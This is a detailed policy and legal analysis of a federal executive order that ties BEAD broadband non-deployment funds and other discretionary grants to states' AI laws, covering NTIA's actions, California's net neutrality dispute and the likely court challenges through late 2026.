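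Either way, the second round reduces the money that the order can withhold, but most of it remains. If "non-deployment funds" means only money that states spend on things other than networks, the exclusion doesn't apply to this round. If the term covers all remaining funds, the exclusion could in principle have applied, but NTIA has opened the round to every state without waiting for a Commerce list. About $19 billion would be left on the lower estimate, and about $12 billion at the top of Santorelli's range.

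Construction could take more of the money later. Minnesota's broadband office has asked to use remaining funds to help existing BEAD winners with rising component costs, and NTIA had not answered when the notice came out. The leftover money may also grow, because new maps led NTIA to ask states to remove hundreds of thousands of satellite locations from their awards. Fierce Network concluded that "non-deployment funds" was no longer a suitable name for this money. If NTIA agreed, it would have trouble applying the exclusion to all of it.

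The day after the notice, an NTIA spokesperson said it was the guidance Roth had promised for the summer, and that guidance on other uses would follow "once NTIA has a better sense" of what the new round would cost. In late September six senators asked NTIA not to wait. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and two other Democrats signed, as did the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy and the independent Angus King. They called the new round "a worthy goal" but wanted NTIA to release the non-deployment money at the same time, for purposes such as workforce training and telehealth. They have a good case on timing, since even the highest estimate for construction leaves billions of dollars that NTIA could release now.

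The round then fell behind schedule. The location lists were due to go out with the notice, but in October NTIA was still working on them and waiting for new coverage data from the FCC (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round*). States received them on 6 November (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). If each stage takes all the time the notice allows, states will finish their lists in February 2027, and NTIA will approve the last plans in August 2027 or later. NTIA could estimate the cost from those lists in February or wait for the bids.

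The wait for non-deployment funds keeps the money available as a threat during the 2027 legislative sessions, but it also weakens the threat. The exclusion is meant to leave states with onerous AI laws worse off than other states, but it has not done so yet because no state can spend the funds. Repealing such a law now would not get a state its money any sooner.

### California and the net neutrality terms

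NTIA has already used BEAD money against another group of state laws, without listing them. In October 2025 Roth announced that states taking the money would have to exempt BEAD providers from price regulation and net neutrality rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth*. Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all websites and apps alike, without blocking some or charging for faster delivery. A month later NTIA wrote the exemption into the contract that every state must sign.

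Under section 50 of NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), a state promises not to enforce net neutrality rules, or any rule that directly or indirectly regulates the rates or terms of broadband service, against a company that wins a BEAD grant. The promise covers the company's affiliates and applies everywhere in the state, so a large provider that wins one small rural project gains an exemption for all its customers there. Roth had spoken of the period of performance, the four years in which a company builds its network, but the contract extends the promise through the years when the federal government keeps a legal interest in the property. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) puts the total at 14 years.

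The state must put the same promise in its contract with each company, which lets the company enforce it. NTIA reminded companies of this in a memo, *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026), which describes the promise as an "enforceable contractual right". According to Telecompetitor's *NTIA tells BEAD subgrantees to flag states that alter required contract language*, NTIA also told companies to report any state that left out or changed the wording, and warned that such a state would put its whole award at risk.

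This pressure worked at least once before the terms existed. In 2025 California lawmakers withdrew a bill to make broadband more affordable after NTIA warned that it would jeopardize the state's $1.86 billion allocation, according to Community Networks' *Experts*. New York's broadband office, by contrast, insisted in the spring of 2026 that all providers follow an existing state law that makes large providers offer low-income households a cheap plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*.

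California had until 1 November 2026 to decide whether to accept its award of about $1.4 billion. *Throw it Back?* (Hearn, 2026) reported that Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to refuse it. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for an open internet, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040. That is an opponent's upper estimate, but even a tenth of it would exceed the grant. But the money would bring broadband to 270,000 people, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026).

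On 3 November the California Public Utilities Commission announced that it had accepted the award and had told the Commerce Department in writing that the terms were vague and did not override state law. According to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026), California still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require a telephone company to serve anyone in its territory who asks. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the administration was giving the state's concerns little weight.

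California has some arguments based on the contract. If the terms conflict with the BEAD statute, the statute controls. Another clause requires grant winners to comply with all applicable state laws, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce some of them. But section 50 is much more specific, and a letter sent on acceptance does not ordinarily change a contract's terms. The dispute will matter most if California enforces one of these rules against a BEAD winner. The company could then use its contract as a defense, and NTIA could threaten the rest of the award.

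Every state has now accepted BEAD money, including California, which was the last to sign, and other states with net neutrality laws. This suggests that states find award terms hard to refuse when the money is for networks they have spent years planning. It is weaker evidence that states will give up their laws, since California signed without conceding that it had given up its own.

California could take the money first and argue afterwards, but the order makes a state on the Commerce list ineligible from the start. A listed state would have to change its law, sue or go without the money. The exclusion is harsher in that respect, although it would put perhaps $400 million at risk in California, less than the state stood to lose in November.

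NTIA could instead copy the net neutrality terms and require states that want remaining funds to promise not to enforce certain AI laws. The first sentence of section 5(a) might allow this for states that are not on the list. This promise would be harder to enforce than the net neutrality terms, because the companies that benefit from those terms sign BEAD contracts and can go to court themselves. Most AI developers have no BEAD contract, so unless NTIA gave them rights under the terms, it would have to monitor the states and punish violations on its own.

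## Conditions on other federal grants

Section 5(b) of the order extends the idea behind the broadband condition to other federal grants but requires much less. Agencies must "assess" their discretionary grant programs, in consultation with the White House's special advisor for AI and crypto, and determine whether they "may" condition those grants on a state's AI laws. By early December 2026, apparently no agency had attached such a condition to any grant.

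### What agencies have to do

Although Section 5 is titled "Restrictions on State Funding", 5(b) does not itself restrict any funding. An agency could review its programs and conclude that it has no power to impose an AI condition on any of them, and an agency that finds it has the power does not have to use it. The order names no program, and *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) points out that the order sets no deadline. It also does not require agencies to publish their conclusions, so some may have finished their assessments without telling the states.

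The final order requires agencies to consult the special advisor, which the leaked draft did not. Bullock thinks this requirement may make agencies slightly more willing to withhold money, although he doubts that David Sacks, the special advisor when Trump signed the order, had enough staff to review every agency's work.

The administration had proposed a narrower version in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan recommended that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) work with agencies that had "AI-related discretionary funding programs". According to MeriTalk, these agencies were to consider a state's AI rules and limit funding if the rules might "hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". For example, an agency paying for AI tutoring software could consider whether state law would keep schools from using it.

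Unlike the Action Plan, Section 5(b) covers grants unrelated to AI and does not require that the state's law interfere with the funded work. A critic quoted by StateScoop said that under the Action Plan "any discretionary grant program could potentially be reviewed and revoked". That was an exaggeration in July 2025, but it fairly describes what agencies must now consider.

### Promises not to enact or enforce

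An agency could make a grant conditional on the state not enacting an AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. If a state already has such a law, the order suggests a binding agreement between the state and the agency that the state will not enforce it during the performance period, when the recipient carries out the funded work.

Both conditions extend beyond the Commerce list to any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, including laws that the Task Force has challenged. A state whose law Commerce has not listed could therefore avoid the broadband exclusion but still have to promise another agency not to enforce that law. A law counts as "challenged" even if the Task Force has not won its case.

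This breadth would make a non-enforcement agreement hard to write. A state could not safely promise to stop enforcing every law that conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, because it could not tell which laws the promise covered. To get a usable agreement, an agency would have to name the laws itself.

The order limits a non-enforcement agreement to the grant's performance period but sets no time limit on the condition against enacting laws. An agency would presumably apply that condition only while the grant ran. It would also have to decide who in the state would be bound by it, because a governor can veto a bill but cannot promise that the legislature will not override the veto. The simplest approach would be to require no promise, check the state's laws before making the award, and stop paying if the legislature later passed a conflicting law.

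### Which money is exposed

An agency usually offers a discretionary grant through a notice of funding opportunity, which sets out the program's purpose, the selection criteria and the conditions that recipients must meet. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), an analysis of more than 40,000 such notices posted between 2009 and 2024, describes them as a "hidden lever" for governing how recipients use AI. A condition under section 5(b) would go further, because it would depend on what the state's legislature and attorney general do, even if the applicant were a health department with no say over AI law.

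One exposed program pays for school counselors and other mental health services in schools. In 2025, the Education Department ended many of these grants midway and cut off more than $2 billion in continuing awards overall, according to Stone (2026) in *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants*.

In a July 2026 filing, the administration's lawyers said that the Energy Department had ended nearly 300 renewable energy grants based "solely" on whether the recipients supported Trump in the 2024 election (Thomas, 2026, *Energy Department pulled grant money from states that didn't vote for Trump*). A state that depends on grants like these has reason to take the threat in section 5(b) seriously, despite its mild wording.

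Medicaid, which provides health coverage to people with low incomes, falls outside section 5(b) because it is a formula program. The federal government pays a share of each state's costs at a rate set by statute, and no agency chooses the recipients. Congress also set a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states, which may be why the order deals with broadband separately.

The total at risk is uncertain. Bullock puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year and says that more than a quarter of it is discretionary. He contrasts that share with mandatory programs such as Medicaid, so he is using the budgeting sense of "discretionary", which means money that Congress appropriates each year. Some of that money is still distributed by formula. For Title I, the main federal program for schools with many poor children, Congress sets the total each year,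 but a statutory formula divides it.

The order does not define "discretionary grant programs." The term most naturally means programs in which an agency chooses the recipients, so the amount exposed is probably well below a quarter of a trillion dollars. Bullock expects even most of these grants to be safe, because Congress did not intend agencies to use them against state AI laws, but he acknowledges that a few statutes may give an agency enough freedom to refuse a grant for almost any reason.

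If a state lost federal grants, organizations that rely on the money it administers would bear part of the loss. The law firm Pillsbury advises such organizations, including infrastructure providers, to consider how these conditions could affect their projects.

### How a non-enforcement agreement might work

Suppose the federal Education Department offers a state's education department $3 million a year for three years to hire school counselors, provided the state agrees not to enforce its law on AI chatbots. That law lets the attorney general seek penalties and lets injured users sue. The order does not explain how such an agreement would work. The details would depend on each state's constitution and statutes, but how state governments are generally organized suggests some likely problems.

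The head of the state's education department would normally sign for the grant. That official can promise how the department will spend the money but does not enforce the chatbot law and cannot speak for the attorney general. In most states voters elect the attorney general, so the governor may not be able to order the attorney general to comply. A careful federal agency would therefore want the attorney general's signature. An attorney general who had campaigned for the chatbot law might well refuse, in which case the schools would lose their counselors.

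Even a willing attorney general might lack the power to promise not to enforce a state's AI law for three years. Attorneys general can choose their cases and leave a law unenforced because other work matters more, but agreeing in advance to ignore every violation is closer to suspending the law, which many state constitutions allow only the legislature to do. A governor's signature would not solve this problem, since governors generally have a duty to see that the laws are carried out. A state court could hold the agreement void, leaving the state unable to keep it.

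The safest course would be for the legislature to authorize the agreement or suspend the chatbot law. That could take longer than the application period, particularly if the legislature meets for only part of the year. Without legislation, a new attorney general elected in the second year might refuse to honor a predecessor's promise.

If the state enforced the law during the grant, the federal agency could stop paying and might try to recover what it had already paid. The chatbot company would probably still owe any penalty, because the agreement would not repeal the law. The company could use the agreement as a defense only if the agreement gave it rights, as NTIA's net neutrality terms do for companies that win BEAD grants.

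Private lawsuits would probably continue even if a state agreed not to enforce its AI law. Injured users would not be parties to the agreement, and neither the governor nor the attorney general could tell the courts to dismiss their cases. Only the legislature could take away the users' right to sue, although the federal agency might argue that a court enforces the law when it awards damages. The agreement would have little effect on a statute like Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act, which people enforce mostly by suing companies. It would matter far more for California's SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce.

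After the three years, the state could enforce its law again, possibly even against earlier violations. Section 5(b) describes a promise "not to enforce any such laws during the performance period", which limits when the state may act but does not clearly excuse violations during that period. If a company broke the chatbot law in the second year, the attorney general could arguably sue in the fourth, provided the deadline for suing had not passed. A cautious company would therefore keep obeying the law throughout. The federal agency could ask the state never to pursue conduct from the grant period, but that would be a larger concession than the order describes.

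A state's promise not to enforce its AI law might also, in practice, never end. State departments hold many grants with overlapping terms, so if several agencies used the condition, one agreement would still bind the state when another expired. If the Education Department instead ended the grant after a year, the state would presumably be free to enforce its law, but it would have given up a year of enforcement for a third of the money.

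### What agencies did in 2026

Web and news searches, covering news up to late November 2026, found no federal grant with a condition about a state's AI laws. The searches did not cover Grants.gov, where agencies post funding notices, so an unreported notice could contain one. A condition on a major program would probably have made news, since states have been quick to sue over other new grant conditions. ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no indication of withholding money over a state's AI law.

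The administration attached election and immigration conditions to disaster and counterterrorism money, and in July 2026 two dozen attorneys general and two governors sued over them. To receive their full share of one homeland security program, states had to take steps such as checking voters' citizenship against a federal database, according to Xinhua's *More than 24 U.S. states sue Trump administration over conditions* (2026). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said it would hold back 20 percent of each award until the recipient proved it had complied. This put at risk at least $148 million of the more than $740 million for the places that sued.

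The suit was one of scores against the administration's use of federal money to pressure states, according to *More than 24 states sue Trump administration after it put conditions* (Casey, 2026). In November, a federal court blocked the administration's new immigration conditions, which were nearly identical to ones the court had already struck down, according to *Attorney General Bonta Blocks Trump Administration’s Latest Attempt* (California Attorney General, 2026).

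A general reluctance to put unrelated conditions on grants therefore cannot explain the lack of AI conditions. More likely, agencies have not added them because they have no deadline and no Commerce list to work from. An agency that did add them could copy FEMA's method and withhold part of a grant until the state signed a non-enforcement agreement.

A broader change to grant rules could make a formal AI condition less necessary. On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed new rules for federal grants. Senior appointees would review applications before an award, and discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Agencies can already end some grants that no longer serve their priorities. The proposal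 would let them end a grant whenever they determined that this was in their interest, to the extent the law permits.

The Congressional Research Service mentions no condition on state AI laws in its summary of selected changes. But under these rules, an appointee could reject a state's grant application because the state's AI law conflicted with the president's policy. The state might never learn the reason, and it could not get the money by signing an agreement not to enforce the law.

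A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September bars OMB from finalizing the proposed rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Because the law also kept the government open, the votes are weak evidence of what members thought of the grant rule. In mid-November, Congress had not yet decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026).

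The block on OMB's proposed grants rule does not suspend section 5(b), which relies on powers that agencies already have. Some agencies are also writing parts of the proposal into their own policies, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, a scientific association. After reading thousands of comments, the National Science Foundation instead removed the provisions of its draft grant policy that were based solely on OMB's proposal.

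## Whether federal law permits the funding conditions

By early December 2026, no court had ruled on the order's funding conditions, because no agency appeared to have imposed one. If an agency does, a state can argue that Congress never authorized the condition, or that the condition violates constitutional limits that would bind even Congress. For broadband funding, the first argument is much stronger. But Congress made BEAD decisions unusually hard to challenge, so a state with a good case might not find a court able to hear it.

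### What the BEAD statute says

Congress divided the BEAD money by a formula in *Grants for broadband deployment* (47 U.S.C. 1702). Each state gets at least $100 million. A tenth of the money depends on how many homes and businesses without service a state has in places that are expensive to reach, and the rest depends on how many it has overall. The formula does not include a state's laws, on AI or anything else.

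A state cannot receive its full allocation until NTIA approves its plans. Under subsection (e), NTIA must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the act, and fits the permitted uses in subsection (f). If NTIA rejects a plan, the state may resubmit it. Once NTIA approves a final plan, it "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation.

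Five of the six entries in subsection (f) name specific uses, such as building networks, mapping and helping people get online. The sixth covers anything else "determined necessary by the Assistant Secretary" to advance the program's goals. The assistant secretary is Roth, the head of NTIA.

### The best case for an AI condition

The government could start from the discretion Congress gave Roth. She decides what is in the public interest, and a state can use the sixth entry only for things she finds necessary. A state that wants money for workforce training, for example, has no right to it. The government could then argue that if Roth may refuse a use everywhere, she may also refuse it only where it would do the least good. AI services need good connections and give people a reason to subscribe. On this argument, a state that drives those services away gets less out of each broadband dollar,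 so Roth may reasonably withhold the money.

Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, partly supported this view in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). He said the statute gives the agency's head a lot of leeway and that a statutory challenge could be difficult, but he also saw possible constitutional problems.

NTIA has already read its powers broadly. It based the net neutrality terms in every BEAD contract on subsection (i), which lets it issue guidance to ensure that projects are completed in a "timely and effective manner". NTIA (2025) reasoned that net neutrality and price rules raise a provider's costs and so make the provider more likely to default on its BEAD project, even if the state applies those rules only outside that project. The order cites only subsections (e) and (f) for the AI condition, but NTIA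 could also rely on (i).

That reasoning is contested. Experts quoted in Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground* thought Roth had misrepresented her authority when she threatened states over similar laws. The reasoning also fits AI laws poorly. NTIA justified the terms by pointing to laws that "specifically target broadband internet service" and burden the companies building the networks, but a frontier AI law imposes no requirements on network builders such as rural telephone cooperatives.

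### Why the statute probably does not allow it

*The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026), published by Lawfare, makes the most detailed case against the condition. McGrail advised a deputy secretary of commerce and now works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, so he is not neutral. But his argument relies mainly on the statute's text and structure, which anyone can check.

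He begins with the phrase "public interest". Courts read such general words in light of the words around them, and here the phrase describes the proposed use of the money. NTIA can therefore ask whether a plan costs too much, relies on poor technology or leaves out unserved homes, but it cannot use the phrase to judge a state's policies in general. The Supreme Court similarly held in 1976 that "public interest" in the federal energy statutes did not let the power regulator ban job discrimination by the companies it oversaw.

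McGrail also argues from the statute's structure. Congress fixed each state's share by formula and told NTIA to redistribute unused money by the same formula. The formula would mean little if NTIA could deny a state its share because it disliked one of the state's laws. McGrail complicates this argument by describing the savings as a pool outside the formula allocations, but the statute creates no such pool. Money that a state saves on construction stays in its allocation unless the state fails to use it by the deadline.

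He also reads the sixth entry in subsection (f) narrowly, because courts usually interpret a catch-all by the specific items before it, and those items concern connecting people to the internet. He adds that the government's theory has no limit. If NTIA may promote any application that runs on a fast network, it could withhold money from states that regulate cryptocurrency.

The catch-all's wording creates another difficulty for the government because it covers uses, not states. Roth could decide that digital skills lessons are unnecessary, but she would find it much harder to explain why California's regulation of chatbots makes them unnecessary there when they are necessary in Ohio. The catch-all also gives her no special authority over the other five uses. A state that wants to buy devices for poor households needs her general approval, but she does not have to find the purchase "necessary".

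States could also rely on the words "shall make available". NTIA had approved all 56 final plans by September 2026, so a state can argue that NTIA now has a duty to release the rest of its allocation. NTIA would presumably answer that it approved only the construction in those plans, because in June 2025 it withdrew its approval for everything else. That answer has some force, since NTIA cannot approve a use for money when the plan proposes none. But the statute allows each state only one final plan, for "the remainder" of its allocation, and does not clearly let NTIA approve part of the money and hold back the rest.

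If a court found the text ambiguous, McGrail expects it to rule for the states. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a matter of "vast economic and political significance." The government could reply that courts have mostly applied the doctrine to regulations, not grants. That reply weakened in 2023, when the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down President Biden's cancellation of student debt, which also concerned federal money. A better reply is that only a few states might lose their shares, which would put much less than $21 billion at stake.

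Broadband Breakfast reported that Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff who advises investors, gave states a "material chance" of persuading a judge that the White House was doing by executive action what Congress should do by legislation. Congress's refusal to enact a similar condition in 2025 supports this argument. Ropes & Gray suggests that Congress's two rejections of preemption could mean it does not intend to stop states from regulating AI. However, courts usually give failed bills little weight, and a vote in 2025 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2021. The vote is mainly useful as evidence that supporters of the condition thought they needed a new statute.

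Five days after Trump signed the order, fourteen senators, six of them Republicans, wrote to Roth that in the 2021 law Congress meant the money first for networks and then for a broader set of uses that serve the program's goals (Office of Senator Luján, 2025). They urged NTIA to preserve states' ability to use the leftover money and did not mention AI. Judges rarely rely on what legislators say after a law has passed, so the letter matters more politically than in court.

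### Clear notice

The Constitution's Spending Clause lets Congress spend for the general welfare and attach conditions to the money. The Supreme Court treats these grants somewhat like contracts. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), it held that Congress must state a condition "unambiguously", so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. The federal law in that case funded services for people with developmental disabilities and listed rights for them. The court held that the list did not bind states because Congress had not clearly made it a condition of the money.

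The BEAD statute fails this test if a court looks only at its text, since a state reading it in 2021 could not have guessed that an AI law would cost it money. The government answers that states would learn of the condition from the AI policy notice before they took any of the remaining funds. McGrail replies that a state must be able to find the condition in the statute, or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes. The dispute therefore depends again on whether Congress gave NTIA the power to impose the condition.

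The timing also helps the states, which joined the program and spent years planning before Trump signed the order. In *Pennhurst* the Supreme Court warned against surprising states with "retroactive" conditions after they had accepted. A late condition looks worse here because the money at issue is what states saved by running the new bidding rounds that NTIA required.

The notice might be clear enough about existing laws, because the Commerce list would name them. It would be less clear about new laws, because a legislature considering a bill on AI in hospitals would have to guess whether Commerce would later call it onerous.

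### Relation to the program's purpose

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The court said a condition must relate to the federal interest in the program, and it found that the drinking age was related to safe highway travel. The test is easy to meet. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition solely for failing it, though lower courts have.

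*Dole* also helps the government because it involved a danger created by differing state laws. Young people had a reason to drive across state lines to drink when drinking ages differed, and a presidential commission had found that this lack of uniformity made the roads more dangerous. The order makes a similar claim when it tells NTIA to explain how fragmented state AI laws threaten BEAD networks. Conway thought this language was an effort to connect the condition to the program, and he expected the most interesting legal question to be how NTIA explained the connection.

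For state AI laws to endanger the networks that BEAD pays for, they would first have to make AI services worse, more expensive or unavailable. That would then have to lead fewer people to subscribe to broadband, or lead subscribers to buy slower plans, and the lost revenue would have to put the networks at risk. This could happen. A rural provider has few customers per mile of cable, and a clinic that uses AI to read scans, or a farm with AI-guided equipment, might pay for a better connection. If an AI company left a state because of its laws, the local provider could lose some business.

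But the laws in dispute seem unlikely to have this effect. California's SB 53 doesn't limit what a customer in a rural county can do with a model, and Colorado's original law mostly concerned decisions in areas such as jobs and loans. A household that wants broadband for video, schoolwork and calls will probably buy it whether or not its state regulates AI used in hiring.

The condition is also poorly suited to preventing the harm it is supposed to prevent. AI developers sell across the country, so if California's law slowed them down, users in Nebraska would suffer as well. Withholding money from California would not help them unless California changed its law. Meanwhile, it would deprive Californians of training, telehealth and devices, which are among the uses of the money most likely to get people to subscribe.

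NTIA's own conduct gives states two more arguments. First, it opened the second construction round to every state in September 2026 without an AI condition. If state AI laws really threatened BEAD networks, a condition would seem to matter most when NTIA is paying to build more of them. Second, in 2025 NTIA made it easier for satellite and wireless services to win funding over fiber, which makes it harder to argue that the quality of AI services was a central purpose of the program. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society told Broadband Breakfast that the administration could not be "savaging" fiber projects while saying it wanted BEAD to promote AI. That overstates the conflict, since most uses of AI do not need fiber and cheaper networks might bring AI to more people.

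NTIA cited economic studies on regulation, investment and operating costs for its net neutrality terms, but it has published nothing comparable on AI laws. McGrail considers it a close question whether the AI condition is related to BEAD's purposes. He doubts the question would decide a case, because a judge who thought AI was one of those purposes would probably find the condition related.

### Coercion

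The Supreme Court found a funding condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had told states to extend Medicaid to more poor adults or risk losing all their Medicaid funding, including their existing funding. That funding made up more than 10 percent of an average state's budget, and the court called the threat "a gun to the head." In *Dole*, by contrast, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget.

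The broadband exclusion falls between the two, closer to *Dole*. McGrail puts the largest losses at roughly 2 to 3 percent of a state's annual spending. West Virginia, for example, has about $570 million in non-deployment money, equal to about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. California has perhaps $400 million at risk, a far smaller share of its budget. A state would lose this money once, whereas Medicaid money comes every year.

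States have one argument that does not depend on how much money they would lose. In *NFIB*, the Supreme Court also objected that Congress was using money for an existing program to push states into what was effectively a new one. States could argue that the order does the same by using broadband money to change AI policy. This might persuade a judge who was already uneasy about the condition, but the Court has never said exactly where pressure becomes coercion, and few judges would want to find coercion in a loss of this size.

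Conditions on discretionary grants would usually involve even less money per grant. But if every agency adopted such a condition under section 5(b), a state could argue that a court should consider the threats together. This argument would be new, and it would be hard to make before the agencies had acted.

### Whether the executive can add its own conditions

*Dole* and *NFIB* were about conditions that Congress wrote. The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and a president has no separate power to put conditions on the money. An agency may add a condition only if a statute lets it. Statutes often do, because Congress cannot write every accounting rule or construction standard. The dispute is over how closely an agency's conditions must relate to the program's subject.

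In 2018, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the Trump administration could not withhold money to pursue its own policy goals without authorization from Congress. The case concerned an order from Trump's first term that told agencies to withhold grants from cities and counties that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The AI order is more carefully written, because it limits the broadband exclusion to what federal law allows. That limit makes the order itself hard to strike down, but NTIA still has only the authority the statute gives it.

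### Getting a court to decide

A change in how courts read statutes would have helped the states. From 1984, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. NTIA could not win just by showing that its reading of "public interest" was plausible.

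Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, and the words "determined necessary by the Assistant Secretary" do that. A court would then decide how far that discretion extends and, in an ordinary case, whether the agency used it reasonably.

The BEAD statute makes NTIA's decisions harder to challenge than most agency decisions. Most lawsuits against agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's authority or is "arbitrary" and poorly reasoned. Subsection (o) of the BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the APA. Under subsection (n), only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., may review them, and it must uphold them unless it finds corruption, fraud, partiality or similar misconduct, so the court could not overturn a decision merely because NTIA poorly explained how AI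 laws harm broadband.

To overcome these limits, states could argue that a condition Congress never authorized is not a decision made "under this section," so subsection (n) does not protect it. McGrail warns that the Supreme Court read this kind of claim narrowly in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) and rejected it where a statute already offered another way to get review. States can answer that a hearing limited to corruption offers no real review of whether NTIA had the power to act.

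Constitutional claims have a better chance than statutory ones, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has closed off all review of them. But the government can cite *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court said that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The federal appeals court in Washington relied on that case in August 2025 to reject aid groups' constitutional claim over money the administration had refused to spend. The same court would hear an appeal in a BEAD case. States would therefore do better to argue that the lack of clear notice violates the Spending Clause than to argue only that NTIA misread its powers.

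Congress might also get to formally review an AI policy notice. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and the exemptions in subsection (o) do not cover that act. In December 2025, GAO concluded that NTIA should have submitted its notice restructuring the program because, as Cooley explains, the notice had changed key requirements of the original 2022 funding rules. An AI policy notice that made some states ineligible would probably count as a rule for the same reason. But the act restricts judicial review, so states probably could not get a court to strike down the AI policy notice for NTIA's failure to submit it.

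### When a state can sue

A state lawsuit filed in December 2026 would probably be premature. Federal courts decide only actual disputes, and under the APA they generally review only "final" actions, which complete an agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. Commerce had not listed any law, and Roth had testified that NTIA had made no final decision on the AI policy notice. A court could not tell which states would lose money, how much, or on what grounds.

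A state would have a much better case once Commerce listed one of its laws and NTIA issued the notice. It probably would not have to apply for the money and be refused before suing. McConnell (2025) rejected a similar requirement in *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation*. The government argued that there was no final action until a state had signed a grant agreement and then lost money. McConnell, the chief federal judge in Rhode Island, held that the department had made its decision when it put the condition into all its grant agreements, because states then had to accept it or give up billions of dollars.

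States could try to sue now over the delay, since NTIA is withholding non-deployment money from all of them and the statute directs it to commit the program's funds "in an expedient manner". But the usual claim for unreasonable delay comes from the APA. NTIA could also reply that it had already awarded the money and was only deciding how states might use it.

A state can also sue too late. If it waits until its grant is canceled, its claim may fall under the Tucker Act, which generally sends claims for money under a federal contract to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award payment but is poorly suited to striking down a policy. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Supreme Court let the administration stop paying for teacher-training grants it had canceled, because the states' claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. In *NIH v. American Public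 Health Association* (August 2025), the Supreme Court suspended the part of a judge's ruling that had restored canceled research grants, but not the part against the policies behind the cancellations.

Both were emergency orders, not final rulings, but they give states a strong reason to challenge a condition before signing. The states in McConnell's case did this, and he rejected the government's Tucker Act argument partly because they had not yet signed an agreement. In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, van Schewick (2026) urged California to challenge the net neutrality terms before signing.

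California instead signed the award and sent a letter reserving its objections. According to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the state's utilities commission wrote that it could not waive its legal duties or bind other state enforcement authorities. NTIA answered that the award terms were "the entire agreement". If the dispute goes to court, the government can now call it a contract dispute, although the BEAD statute's rule on where to sue would complicate that argument. A state that is offered non-deployment money in return for not enforcing its AI laws would face the same choice.

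### How courts have treated other grant conditions

This administration has lost most of the comparable cases described here, though not always on grounds that would help in a BEAD case. One of the closest comparisons is McConnell's ruling of 4 November 2025. Twenty states challenged a requirement that recipients of any federal transportation grant cooperate with immigration enforcement. They argued that the Department of Transportation had no authority to impose it and that it violated the APA and the Spending Clause. McConnell granted them summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. The government appealed on 2 January 2026 but dropped the appeal three weeks later, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOT Terms and Conditions*. The ruling is therefore final, but as a district court decision it does not bind other judges.

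Another judge of the same court had ruled in September 2025 that immigration conditions on disaster and security grants were arbitrary under the APA and violated the Spending Clause. A commentary in Reason (2025) agrees that the conditions were ambiguous and unrelated to the grants, and adds that Congress had never authorized them, but calls coercion "more debatable". The Department of Homeland Security later put similar language back into its award terms. It said it could warn states of conditions that would apply if it won on appeal, and that the remaining dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, according to Ocean State Media's *Judge accuses Homeland Security of bullying states into accepting conditions*. A state that won against an AI condition might similarly have to return to court to enforce the ruling.

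The Ninth Circuit's *County of King v. Turner* (2026) carries more weight because it is an appellate decision. Local governments had challenged housing and transportation grant conditions concerning diversity programs, "gender ideology", abortion and immigration. On 25 August 2026 the court largely upheld an injunction against the conditions. It first considered whether they exceeded the agencies' statutory authority. According to PublicCEO's *Santa Clara County and Broad Coalition Win Major Ninth Circuit Decision* (2026), it held that agencies could not apply diversity-related conditions to a recipient's whole organization, including programs that receive no federal money. But the court agreed that the government may require the programs it funds to comply with Title VI, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programs.

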